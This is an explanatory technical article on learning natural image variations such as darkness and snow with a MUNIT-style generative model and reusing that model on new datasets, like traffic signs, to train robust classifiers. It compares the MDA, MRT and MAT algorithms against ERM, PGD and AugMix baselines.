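# Reusing a learned model of natural image variation on new datasets to make classifiers robust

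## The question, the setting and the baselines

Image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "stop sign" to pictures, often lose accuracy when the weather or the light changes. A generative model, a neural network that produces images, can learn such a change from examples and apply it to other pictures. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, asked whether a change learned from one dataset can be applied to another, with street signs as their example. Suppose an engineer needs a classifier for American signs to work at night, but has photographs of those signs only by day, along with photographs of European signs by day and by night. The paper's proposal is to learn the change from day to night on the European photographs and apply it to the American ones.

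The European photographs are the model dataset. They include both clear and changed images, which don't need to be labelled or matched, so a sign in the night pictures need not appear in the day pictures. The American photographs are the new dataset, which provides only labelled clear images for training. No network trains on changed images from this dataset, even without labels, and they are used only in the final test.

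The network that learns the change is a variation model, G(x, δ). It takes an image x and a nuisance parameter δ, a short list of numbers that sets how and how strongly the image changes, and returns the same scene under the new conditions. Reuse means running G on the new dataset with its weights unchanged. "Without retraining" refers only to the variation model. The classifier must still be trained on the new dataset, using the labelled day images and the night versions that G makes of them, which keep the labels of the originals. An American classifier already in service must therefore be trained again to benefit from a European variation model.

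Changed images are often scarce. In *Zero-Shot Deep Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Wu and Ernst (2017), writing from a Siemens laboratory, list reasons a company may be unable to collect them: unsuitable equipment in the field, product deadlines, budgets, and rules on importing and exporting data. Labelling the images also takes time. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report in *ACDC* that a professional team needed 3.3 hours on average to label one driving photograph taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, pixel by pixel.

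### Distribution shift and the neighbouring problems

Night photographs cause trouble for a classifier trained on a different distribution of images. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines domain shift, also called distribution shift, as a difference between the distribution of images and labels at deployment, p_T(x, y), and the training distribution, p_S(x, y). Snow and darkness are examples of covariate shift, which *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) defines as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. A stop sign looks different in snow, for instance, but its correct label doesn't change. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites a rise in the error of modern classifiers from 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test photographs to 64% on artificially corrupted copies of them.

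The street-sign example contains two shifts, each affecting a different network. The American classifier must handle the change from day to night. The variation model, G, was trained on European signs, and American ones differ in shape, wording and type, so G must darken objects that were absent from its training data. Reuse can work only if darkness can be modelled separately from the objects it falls on. It also depends on the label still being correct after the change, which it may not be in very bad conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues note that whole regions of such images are unreadable even to people.

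Several established fields address similar problems. Domain adaptation, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes it, uses labelled data from one domain to perform a task in another by reducing the differences between the two. In the unsupervised version, the engineer also has unlabelled images from the target domain. For the American classifier, those would be night photographs of American signs, which the engineer doesn't have. Even with such images, adaptation can make a model worse. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted a clear-weather driving model to bad conditions and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale of 0 to 100. The model scored 38.0 before adaptation, 45.7 after adaptation with a method called FDA, and 33.4 with another called AdaptSegNet.

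Domain generalisation uses no target images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes the task as generalising from a family of training distributions to unseen test distributions. The engineer would need labelled American signs in several conditions, such as noon, fog and dusk, and would hope that by learning to ignore the differences between them, the classifier also learned to ignore the effects of night. But in the reuse setting, the new dataset has labelled images in only one condition.

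The most similar existing approach is zero-shot domain adaptation. Peng and colleagues wanted to recognise coloured digits but had only grey digits to train on, so they learned the relation between grey and colour from pictures of clothing, which they had in both versions. Their method needs matched pairs because it trains one network to represent a grey picture the same way another network represents its coloured counterpart. *Adversarial Learning for Zero-shot Domain Adaptation* (2020) is closer to the street-sign proposal because it synthesises the missing target images, but it trains a further generator for the task of interest, whereas reuse would leave the existing one unchanged. All of this work, like reuse, assumes that the relation between the two domains is similar for objects irrelevant to the task, such as clothing, and relevant ones, such as digits. Peng and colleagues state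 this assumption explicitly. In *Zero-shot domain adaptation based on dual-level mix and contrast*, Yu and Sakuma (2024) explain that it can fail because features that are stable across domains for one task carry a bias from that task's images and may not be stable for another. A variation model can have the same fault if it has learned features of European signs along with those of night.

### The baselines

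A reused variation model has to beat methods that need no such model. Three of these methods recur as baselines from the 2020 study onwards, and *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three in its tests at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the classifier weights w that give the lowest average loss on the n training images as they are:

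$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(x_j,y_j;w)$$

The loss ℓ grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The sum includes only American day photographs, so accuracy at night does not affect it. Any robustness is therefore a by-product of training, and ERM is the minimal baseline for every comparison.

Adversarial training grew out of a different failure. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person notices nothing and still make the classifier give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to train on the worst alteration within a fixed limit:

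$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\eta,y;w)\Big]$$

Here η holds one change for every pixel value, and the norm bound limits the size of each change to ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted η can cause, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution by projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to it, and repeats. Robey and colleagues used a step of 0.01, twenty steps per batch of images, and ε = 8/255, which limits each change to 8 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

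Snow does not fit inside such a bound, because a white flake in front of a dark sign can shift a pixel by 200 levels. Raising ε would allow for this, but once ε reaches half the brightness range, every pixel can move to middle grey. A stop sign and a yield sign can then both be altered into the same blank grey square, which no classifier can label correctly for both. The bound allows any pattern of change as long as each pixel changes only a little, whereas snow changes many pixels a lot, but in a few characteristic patterns that leave the scene recognisable. Robey and colleagues point out that the bounded alteration is a very simple variation model, G(x, δ) = x + δ. Its δ contains as many numbers as the image has pixel values, which is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image. For their learned variation models, they found that two numbers were enough on small images such as handwritten digits, and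 eight on larger photographs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, formally separate the two aims. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small alteration, tailored to the classifier under attack. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over changes that don't depend on the classifier, such as fog or blur. Training for adversarial robustness can still help somewhat with natural changes, since they found that one adversarial defence made predictions considerably steadier under mild everyday disturbances. PGD is therefore a reasonable baseline for mild changes, such as slightly different lighting, but a doubtful one for severe changes, such as a blizzard. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it also increases training time about tenfold and substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

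AugMix, their own method, belongs to ordinary data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. The alterations are simple operations that programmers have written by hand, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. For each training image the algorithm builds three chains of one to three random operations, blends the three results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original:

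$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Long chains of operations tend to make a picture unrealistic, and the blending limits this. AugMix makes two such versions of every image and adds a term to the loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is larger when the classifier's predictions for the original and the two versions differ more. AugMix is a strong baseline on synthetic corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with fifteen kinds of synthetic corruption, the average error over four network designs was 29.0% with standard training, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix.

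Two details of AugMix affect later comparisons. Its designers left out operations that directly adjust brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, as well as noise and blur, so that the test corruptions would be new to the classifier. The published AugMix therefore lacks the most direct adjustments for a lighting test, although some of its remaining operations, such as reducing the number of colour levels, also change the brightness of parts of an image. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used a modified AugMix that keeps the mixing but replaces the Jensen-Shannon term with the sum of the ordinary losses on clean and mixed images. They also argue that hand-written operations cannot convincingly imitate the texture of snow or the streaks of rain, which is the main argument for learning the change from data.

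Robey and colleagues stress that all the classifiers in their reuse experiments train on the same images from the new dataset. But G also adds what it learned from the changed images of the model dataset, which the baselines lack. A lead over ERM or PGD is therefore evidence that this knowledge is useful on the new dataset, but weaker evidence about the training algorithm.

### The datasets

Few datasets show the same kinds of object in both clear and changed conditions, so researchers often add snow or fog with software. The datasets that recur in the experiments include both real and artificial changes.

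- MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Several variants keep the format and change the content: Fashion-MNIST shows clothing, EMNIST letters, KMNIST cursive Japanese characters and QMNIST further digits, while MNIST-M sets the digits against patches of colour photographs. USPS is a separate set of digits from American mail.
- SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers. Its differences in light are real; Robey and colleagues sorted the images by average pixel value, counting those below 60 as dark and those above 180 as bright.
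- GTSRB, the German traffic sign benchmark, has 51,840 annotated images of 43 types of sign. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, note that its makers recorded it in daytime, so its darkest images are dim day photographs and not night scenes.
- CURE-TSR, which Temel and colleagues built, has more than two million images of 14 types of sign, cropped from Belgian street video and from scenes made in a game engine. Video-effects software added twelve conditions, among them snow, rain, haze and darkness, at five levels of severity. Level 0 is the clear image and level 5 the most extreme.
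- ImageNet-C applies fifteen synthetic corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended it for testing only and asked researchers not to train on it. A variation model that learns snow from ImageNet-C images departs from that rule, and the resulting scores are not comparable with those of methods that keep to it.
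- ACDC has 4,006 real driving photographs from Switzerland, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each with a view of the same place in clear daylight. Its labels mark every pixel as road, car, person and so on, which suits it to segmentation, the task of dividing a scene into labelled regions, more than to classifying whole images.

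## How a variation model is learned and used to train a classifier

Some variation models need no learning, because a programmer can simply write them. Robey and colleagues give the background colour of MNIST digits as an example. Their function takes a digit x and a colour δ = (r, g, b) and paints that colour over every pixel with a value of 12 or less, which on MNIST means the black background. A function that rotates an image is just as short, with a single angle as its δ. Both have the form of every variation model in the paper,

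$$G:\ \mathbb{R}^d\times\Delta\to\mathbb{R}^d$$

where d is the number of pixel values and Δ, the nuisance space, is the set of allowed settings δ. No formula describes how a street looks after a snowfall, so for weather and nightfall the function has to come from examples.

### The learning goal

Call the clear images of the model dataset domain A and the changed ones domain B. In the street-sign example, A contains the European signs by day and B the European signs by night. Their distributions are P_A and P_B, and P_Δ is a simple distribution over the settings, such as a uniform or Gaussian one. Drawing a day image x from P_A and a setting δ from P_Δ, and then computing G(x, δ), gives a random artificial night image. Robey and colleagues want these artificial images to have the same distribution as the real ones:

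$$\mathbb{P}_B = G\,\#\,(\mathbb{P}_A\times\mathbb{P}_\Delta)$$

The symbol # denotes the push-forward, the distribution that comes out of G when x and δ go in at random. The randomness of δ is necessary because one clear photograph is compatible with many changed ones. A sunny street could have a dusting of snow or be in the middle of a blizzard, and nothing in the sunny picture decides between them. In practice G is a network with weights θ, and training looks for the weights that bring the two distributions as close together as possible:

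$$\theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname{dist}\big(\mathbb{P}_B,\ G_\theta\,\#\,(\mathbb{P}_A\times\mathbb{P}_\Delta)\big)$$

Here dist is some measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The goal compares only whole distributions, so it needs no labels or matched pairs, but it is also too weak on its own. Suppose A and B contain equal numbers of stop signs and yield signs. A network that turned every daytime stop sign into a night-time yield sign, and every daytime yield sign into a night-time stop sign, would match P_B perfectly. The classifier would then train on night images that all had the wrong label. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls translation without pairs "inherently ill-posed" for this kind of reason and says it needs additional constraints. Robey and colleagues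 used that paper's image translator, MUNIT, for most of their variation models.

### MUNIT: content and style

MUNIT assumes that each image has a content code, drawn from a set that both domains share, and a style code, which is specific to the image's domain. Huang and colleagues use "content" for the spatial structure of an image and "style" for the way that structure is rendered. For a traffic sign, the content would include the outline, border and lettering, and the style would include the darkness and colour cast.

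*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) recounts that an earlier translator, UNIT, assumed that the two domains share the whole code. This makes it hard for one day image to have many night versions. When Huang and colleagues tested UNIT, its outputs for the same input were almost identical. In MUNIT, the domains share only the content, so the style can vary.

The system has an encoder and a decoder for each domain. The day encoder, Enc_A, splits a day image into a content code c and a day style s_A, and the day decoder, Dec_A, rebuilds the image from these two codes. Enc_B and Dec_B do the same for night images. To translate a day image into a night image, MUNIT combines parts of both pairs:

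1. The content part of the day encoder computes c from the day image. The day style plays no further role.
2. A random number generator draws a night style s_B from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate.
3. The night decoder turns c and s_B into a night image.

The variation model is therefore

$$G(x,\delta)=\mathrm{Dec}_B\big(\mathrm{Enc}^c_A(x),\ \delta\big)$$

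and the nuisance parameter δ is a night style code. MUNIT learns the opposite translation, from night to day, at the same time, but Robey and colleagues don't use it.

The architecture limits what each code can hold. The content encoder keeps a grid of features, so it preserves information about where things are. The style encoder averages its features over all positions and reduces them to a few numbers, eight in the original MUNIT. In the decoder, the style acts through an operation called adaptive instance normalisation. For a feature channel z, which is one layer of values spread over the image, the operation computes

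$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(z)=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta$$

where μ(z) and σ(z) are the mean and standard deviation of the channel, and a small network calculates γ and β from the style code. The same rescaling and the same shift apply at every position. A style code can thus make a whole picture darker or its snow denser, but it has no direct way to put an octagon in the middle. Information about the octagon has to pass through the content code.

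### The losses

MUNIT trains all these networks together on a weighted sum of four losses. The formulas below show the terms for day images and day-to-night translation. Each loss also has a matching term for the other domain.

The image reconstruction loss measures how well an encoder and decoder reproduce their own input:

$$\mathcal{L}_x=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathrm{Dec}_A(\mathrm{Enc}_A(x_A))-x_A\big\|_1+\dots$$

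The norm adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. A low loss means that content and style together contain nearly everything in the image.

The next two losses compare codes instead of pixels. After a translation, the night encoder processes the artificial night image, and the codes it finds should equal the ones that went into the decoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathrm{Enc}^c_B(\mathrm{Dec}_B(c_A,s_B))-c_A\big\|_1+\dots$$

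$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathrm{Enc}^s_B(\mathrm{Dec}_B(c_A,s_B))-s_B\big\|_1+\dots$$

The content loss 𝓛_c is high if the structure of the day image is lost. The style loss 𝓛_s is high if the decoder does not use the random style, because no encoder could then recover that style from the output.

Nothing so far makes the artificial images look like night. That is the purpose of the GAN loss, named after generative adversarial networks. A further network, the discriminator D_B, estimates the probability that an image is a real night photograph:

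$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1-D_B(\mathrm{Dec}_B(c_A,s_B))\big)+\mathbb{E}\,\log D_B(x_B)+\dots$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the encoders and decoders to lower it. With the best possible discriminator, the value depends only on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and artificial night images, so this loss supplies the "dist" in the learning goal. Huang and colleagues used a variant of it based on squared errors in their experiments. The complete problem is

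$$\min_{\mathrm{Enc},\,\mathrm{Dec}}\ \max_{D_A,\,D_B}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_x+\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_s$$

with the same weights of 10, 1 and 1 in the 2018 and 2020 papers.

Huang and colleagues tested the three reconstruction losses by removing them one at a time from a system that turned outline drawings of shoes into photographs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the more accurate of two results. The version without image reconstruction beat the full system in only 6.0% of comparisons, the version without content reconstruction in 20.7%, and the version without style reconstruction in 28.6%. Removing the style loss also reduced the average difference between two outputs for the same drawing, measured with network features, from 0.109 to 0.070, and many of the outputs were nearly identical. This would be a serious fault in a variation model, because searching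 for the most difficult δ is useless if every δ produces the same result.

Even together, the four losses don't rule out the swap of stop and yield signs. The night encoder could give yield signs the content codes that the day encoder gives stop signs, and every reconstruction would still succeed. The architecture makes this unlikely, because the content code is a spatial grid and preserving a sign's shape is easier for the networks than redrawing an octagon as a triangle.

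### Why the split is a reason to expect reuse to work

When a G that learned to render European signs at night is given an American sign, its content encoder extracts that sign's structure. The style code δ is sampled at random, so it carries no information from any particular European photograph. If the content code holds only structure and the style code holds only rendering, the decoder can render the American sign at night as it did the European ones.

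A theorem by Huang and colleagues gives this some support. They proved that if the networks have enough capacity and training reaches its optimum, the content codes of the two domains have the same distribution, and the style codes follow the Gaussian from which MUNIT draws them. The content codes as a group then no longer differ between day and night images, as we would expect if the model separated light from objects cleanly. But the theorem covers only images from domains A and B. An American sign can have a shape or lettering that the content encoder never processed in training, and the decoder then has to render a code unlike any it has rendered before. The split is therefore a reason to expect reuse to work, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. Success also depends on how well G has learned, as Robey and colleagues found when they trained classifiers with partly trained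 variation models.

What counts as content also depends on the data. Huang and colleagues also trained MUNIT to translate between house cats, big cats and dogs. The translated animals mostly kept their pose, but their species changed and their shapes changed considerably. Species was part of the style here because it differed between the two domains. Similarly, if the European day photographs came from city streets and the night photographs from motorways, the domains would differ in the types of sign as well as in the light, and G could learn to change both. The engineer doesn't have to label the images but does need roughly the same mix of objects in each domain, so Robey and colleagues take A and B from the same dataset. They assume that the content code contains the information about the label, and Robey repeats this assumption in his later account. However, MUNIT doesn't use any labels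 that could enforce it.

### The training objective

Once the engineer has trained G on the European images, its weights stay fixed and the classifier trains on labelled American day images (x, y). Robey and colleagues define the aim as

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w\big)\Big]$$

This is the adversarial training objective with G(x, δ) in place of the altered image x + η, so the inner maximum is now the current classifier's highest loss on any night version of x.

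Adversarial training searches all images within a small distance of x, while the new objective searches only the images that G can make from x. These images form a surface with as many dimensions as δ has numbers. For a 32×32 colour image and a δ of two numbers, this is a two-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The surface can extend far from x, since a night photograph differs from a day photograph in almost every pixel.

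Robey and colleagues made Δ a box in which every number of δ lies between −1 and 1, but MUNIT trains with styles drawn from a Gaussian, which often fall outside the box. A Gaussian draw of two numbers lands inside it about 47% of the time, and a draw of eight numbers only about 5% of the time. The box therefore leaves out the more extreme styles on which the decoder trained, so "worst case" in the objective means the worst case among fairly typical nights. Robey and colleagues say the limits could have been chosen differently, and they leave other sizes to future work. In their 2026 tests, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues treat the size of the space as an adjustable setting, which they call severity.

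The objective also leaves out the unaltered images, because G always returns an image in the style of domain B. A classifier trained on this objective alone could become good at classifying night images but worse at classifying daytime ones. All three of the paper's algorithms therefore add the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, weighted by a λ between 0 and 1. Robey and colleagues used λ = 1.

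### Three algorithms: MDA, MRT and MAT

As in adversarial training, the algorithms can only approximate the inner maximum, here because the loss can have many separate peaks as δ varies. They differ in how they choose δ. Each has a setting k, which means something different in each algorithm, and each updates the classifier after every minibatch, a small group of images. Most experiments used minibatches of 64 images. Robey and colleagues reduced this to 32 for ImageNet because the graphics card must hold several copies of every image.

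Model-based data augmentation (MDA) doesn't look for a maximum at all. For each image it draws k random settings and trains on all the resulting versions together with the original:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\big(G(x,\delta_i),y;w\big)+\lambda\,\ell(x,y;w)$$

The usual setting is k = 3. The idea is that training on a wide variety of nights may prepare the classifier as well as training on the hardest night would.

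Model-based robust training (MRT) also draws k random settings, usually 10, but trains only on the original image and the version with the highest loss. With more draws, that loss comes closer to the true maximum.

Model-based adversarial training (MAT) replaces random draws with a gradient search. It starts from δ = 0, the centre of the box, and repeats the step

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\big[\delta+\alpha\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(G(x,\delta),y;w)\big]$$

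k times, usually 10. This is the PGD procedure of adversarial training applied to two or eight numbers instead of thousands, where α sets the length of the step and Π_Δ moves δ back into the box if it has left it. It requires derivatives of G, which a neural network on the engineer's own computer can supply. MDA and MRT need only the finished images, so they can also work with a generator that gives no access to its derivatives, as may be the case with an image editor that takes a written instruction instead of δ.

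Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier's loss on one daytime stop sign is 0.2 and that λ = 1. Three random draws of δ (k = 3) give night versions with losses of 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. MRT keeps the version with the highest loss and trains on 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. MDA trains on all three, for a total of 0.4 + 1.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.4. MRT puts more emphasis on the hardest night version, even though its total is smaller. That version supplies 1.1 of the 1.3 in MRT but less than half of the 2.4 in MDA, where the rest comes from the two easier night versions and the daytime image.

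MAT starts at δ = 0 and follows the gradient of the loss upward for ten steps, instead of using the three draws. It then trains on the clear image and the night version produced by the final δ. The loss on that night version may be higher than 1.1, or it may be lower if the search reached a small peak and missed a larger one.

The text of the 2020 paper describes MRT as in this example, with a separate choice for every image, but its pseudocode makes one choice for the whole minibatch. It draws one δ for each image, adds up the losses, repeats this k times and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. Suppose a batch has two images, and the first set of draws gives losses of 0.4 and 1.5 while the second gives 1.1 and 0.3. The totals are 1.9 and 1.4, so the algorithm keeps the first set, and the classifier trains on the version of the first image with a loss of 0.4, although the other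 draw gave that image a loss of 1.1.

In a batch of 64, hard and easy draws mostly cancel out, so the total loss differs little from one set of draws to the next. If the losses vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, choosing by batch raises the average loss only an eighth as much as choosing by image. MRT as printed is therefore closer to MDA with a single draw than to a search for the worst case. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues define MRT with a separate choice for each example, so results reported for MRT may come from algorithms of different strength.

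### What each algorithm costs

Searching for a difficult δ takes time even when each alteration takes little compute. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) trained classifiers on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. This took about six times as long as standard training because the classifier had to process ten candidates before every update. With a learned variation model, every candidate must also pass through the image translator. MAT needs even more compute because each of its steps calculates derivatives back through both the classifier and the translator.

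Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured training times on traffic signs and found that MAT took longest, followed by MRT, MDA, PGD and standard training. Their MDA draws only once per image, yet it was slower than ten-step PGD, presumably because the translator is much larger than their four-layer classifier. Robey and colleagues used the same classifier design for everything except ImageNet, where a larger classifier would make the translator's share of the training time smaller.

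MDA's settings don't depend on the classifier's state, so an engineer could generate and store the night images once, then reuse them for several classifiers. MAT has to run G throughout training because the worst δ changes as the classifier learns. None of the methods adds computation after training, because the classifier then runs without G.

### How much search helps

Robey and colleagues tested the effect of k using SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They trained classifiers on dark photographs and tested them on bright ones. Their variation model had learned the change in brightness from SVHN itself, so the experiment compares the algorithms and does not involve reuse. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

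| k | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| 5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 75.7 |
| 20 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 79.9 |
| 50 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 76.3 |

With k = 1, MDA and MRT are the same algorithm, because each makes one random draw and trains on it along with the clear image. Their scores still differ by half a point, which must be chance. MRT gained 2.0 points between one draw and twenty, and MDA lost 2.0 points between one draw and fifty, but the table has no error bars, and these differences could also be largely chance. For this shift, one random draw per image did nearly as well as anything else.

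The change in MAT is harder to dismiss. Its accuracy fell by 6.3 points when the number of steps rose from one to five, and it stayed below the original score at every higher setting, despite a partial recovery at twenty steps. Robey and colleagues suggest that MAT finds more challenging images with more steps. This alone doesn't explain the drop, since the method is meant to train on challenging images. It would if the search led to settings at which G produces images too distorted to resemble any real photograph.

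Engstrom and colleagues' work on rotations and shifts suggests another explanation. They found that the loss has many local maxima as a function of these few parameters, and that gradient search often gets stuck on them. Trying 775 combinations on a grid fooled a classifier much more effectively than 200 gradient steps. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms this result. The loss may behave similarly as a function of a variation model's style codes. A grid search would be possible for a δ of two numbers, where 20 values of each give 400 combinations. For eight numbers, even five values of each give 390,625 combinations per image, so random draws are the practical alternative.

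Other results in the paper also limit what we can conclude from the table. In another experiment on the same SVHN shift, with the usual settings, Robey and colleagues report 70.9% for MRT and 52.2% for MAT, compared with 82.6% and 75.7% in the table. They don't explain these gaps of 11.7 and 23.5 points, which are larger than any effect of k. They recommend MAT for a single challenging source of variation, and MRT or MDA for data with many different levels of variation. SVHN brightness looks like a single source, yet MAT did worst on it in both experiments at the usual settings.

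*Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres, 2024) repeated the experiment and got a different ranking. It reused a variation model trained by Robey and colleagues and trained five classifiers with each method, again on dark SVHN images. The bright test images were made with a standard software operation instead of being selected from bright photographs. On the brightest images, standard training reached 44.3% accuracy, MDA 78.4%, MRT 79.8% and MAT 80.3%. MAT's results varied by 0.2 points between runs, compared with 2.1 for MDA. MAT's gradient search therefore does not always perform as poorly as it did in the 2020 table.

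The 2024 experiment also included two hybrids, which start the gradient search from a better place than δ = 0. The one that starts from a random draw reached 78.2%, and the one that starts from the worst of several draws reached 76.9%. Neither did as well as plain MAT, which suggests that false peaks were not the main problem, since a better starting point should have helped avoid them.

AugMix scored 82.6% in the same test, higher than every method that used the learned variation model. For this experiment, its operations included the brightness adjustment that produced the test images, so it trained directly on the change being tested. A programmer can write that adjustment in one line of code, and learning it from data gave no accuracy advantage here.

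## Lighting and snow learned elsewhere and reused on traffic signs

Robey and colleagues ran three tests of reuse on traffic signs, which are close to their example of the engineer with American signs. All three used CURE-TSR as the new dataset. The classifiers trained on signs without the change in lighting or snow, then were tested on darker, snowy or brighter ones.

For the darkness variation model, MUNIT learned to turn bright photographs from GTSRB, the German traffic sign benchmark, into dark ones. For snow and higher brightness, it learned from ImageNet photographs and the artificially corrupted copies in ImageNet-C. None of the variation models was trained on CURE-TSR images. Every classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and it took 32×32-pixel images of signs as input. The table gives the percentage of changed test signs that each classifier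 labelled correctly.

| Change | Model dataset | ERM | PGD | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright to dark | GTSRB | 47.6 | 43.6 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 67.8 |
| Clear to snowy | ImageNet and ImageNet-C | 52.0 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 59.4 |
| Dark to bright | ImageNet and ImageNet-C | 41.5 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 47.5 |

All three algorithms beat both baselines in every test. The best result with a reused model beat standard training by 25.4 points on dark signs, 10.2 on snowy signs and 6.0 on bright signs. These gains removed about half of the errors on dark signs, a fifth on snowy signs and a tenth on bright signs. Even the best classifier mislabelled more than half of the bright signs.

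The table has no error bars. In his dissertation, Robey reports the darkness test as the result of five trials, also without a spread. A gain of 25.4 points is unlikely to be chance, but the gains on bright signs are less certain. The three algorithms have similar gains there, at 5.1, 5.2 and 6.0 points, which is some reassurance. However, all three gains are measured against the same ERM score, so they would all be inflated if the standard classifiers happened to score low.

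The search for difficult settings contributed little to the result on dark signs. Training on one random dark version of each sign was enough to get the whole benefit. Robey lists the 73.0% under MRT with a single random draw and gives 71.4% for the paper's usual ten. MAT, which uses a gradient search, scored lowest of the three.

### Why darkness carried over better

The gain on dark signs may be large because GTSRB also contains road signs. German and Belgian signs share most of their shapes and colours, so a content encoder trained on one should work well on the other. An encoder trained on ImageNet, where most objects look nothing like a sign, may lose details that matter, such as the digits of a speed limit.

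Three results can't settle this, because the tests differ in more than the objects. No two tests used the same change with models learned from different datasets. In the two brightness tests, the GTSRB model darkens images while the ImageNet model brightens them, and these changes may damage a picture differently. If a camera or a program makes an image too bright, the lighter shades all end up at the maximum pixel value of 255 and become indistinguishable, so a pale symbol on a white sign can vanish. Moderate darkening keeps more of the differences between shades, although the darkest ones can also merge. Since a classifier can learn to use faint differences but can't recover lost ones, the smaller gain on bright signs may have little to do with ImageNet.

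Robey's dissertation includes a fourth test, which the table in the 2020 paper omits. The test used a model learned from GTSRB that turns dark photographs into bright ones, and evaluated the classifiers on CURE-TSR signs at the third of five levels of overexposure. Standard training scored 66.0%, PGD 64.7%, MRT with ten draws 66.6%, MDA 66.4% and MAT 72.8%. Although the model was again learned from road signs, the largest gain over standard training was only 6.8 points, and MRT and MDA each gained less than one point.

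The results suggest that familiar objects alone don't explain the gain of 25.4 points. With GTSRB as the source, switching from darkening to brightening reduced the best gain from 25.4 to 6.8 points. Using ImageNet as the source for brightening instead gave a similar best gain of 6.0 points.

The second comparison is harder to interpret than the first because the two tests differed in difficulty. Standard training scored 66.0% in the test with the GTSRB model and 41.5% in the test with the ImageNet model, so the GTSRB test had fewer errors left to correct. MAT removed a fifth of the errors with the GTSRB model and a tenth with the ImageNet model. But MRT and MDA gained about five points with the ImageNet model and less than one with the GTSRB model.

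An appendix reports that MRT and MDA beat standard training by almost 10 points in this fourth test, which doesn't match the scores in the table. It also reports that the baselines' results varied considerably between runs. A gain of a few points in this test is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

A better experiment would train one darkening model on ImageNet and another on GTSRB, then test both on the same dark CURE-TSR signs. A third darkening model, trained on CURE-TSR itself, would show how much improvement was possible. Robey and colleagues report such a model for snow but not for brightness.

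### Brightness is not night

For these tests, Robey and colleagues sorted the GTSRB images by mean pixel value, as they did for SVHN. They counted images above 170 as bright and images below 40 as dark, limits they describe as somewhat subjective. They introduce the tests with the example of European signs photographed by day and by night, but none of the tests uses photographs chosen for the time of day.

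Mean pixel value is a crude measure of the light on a sign. A sign has a higher mean in front of a bright sky than in front of a dark hedge, and a mostly white sign has a higher mean than a dark blue one in the same light. The bright and dark groups may therefore contain different mixes of signs and backgrounds, and MUNIT can learn these differences along with the change in light. The large gain on CURE-TSR shows that the GTSRB model learned something useful about darkness, but it may have learned these other differences too.

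Night also changes more than an image's average brightness. Headlights make a reflective sign shine against dark surroundings, street lamps add a colour cast, and long exposures blur moving objects. The GTSRB model had little chance to learn these effects from daytime photographs.

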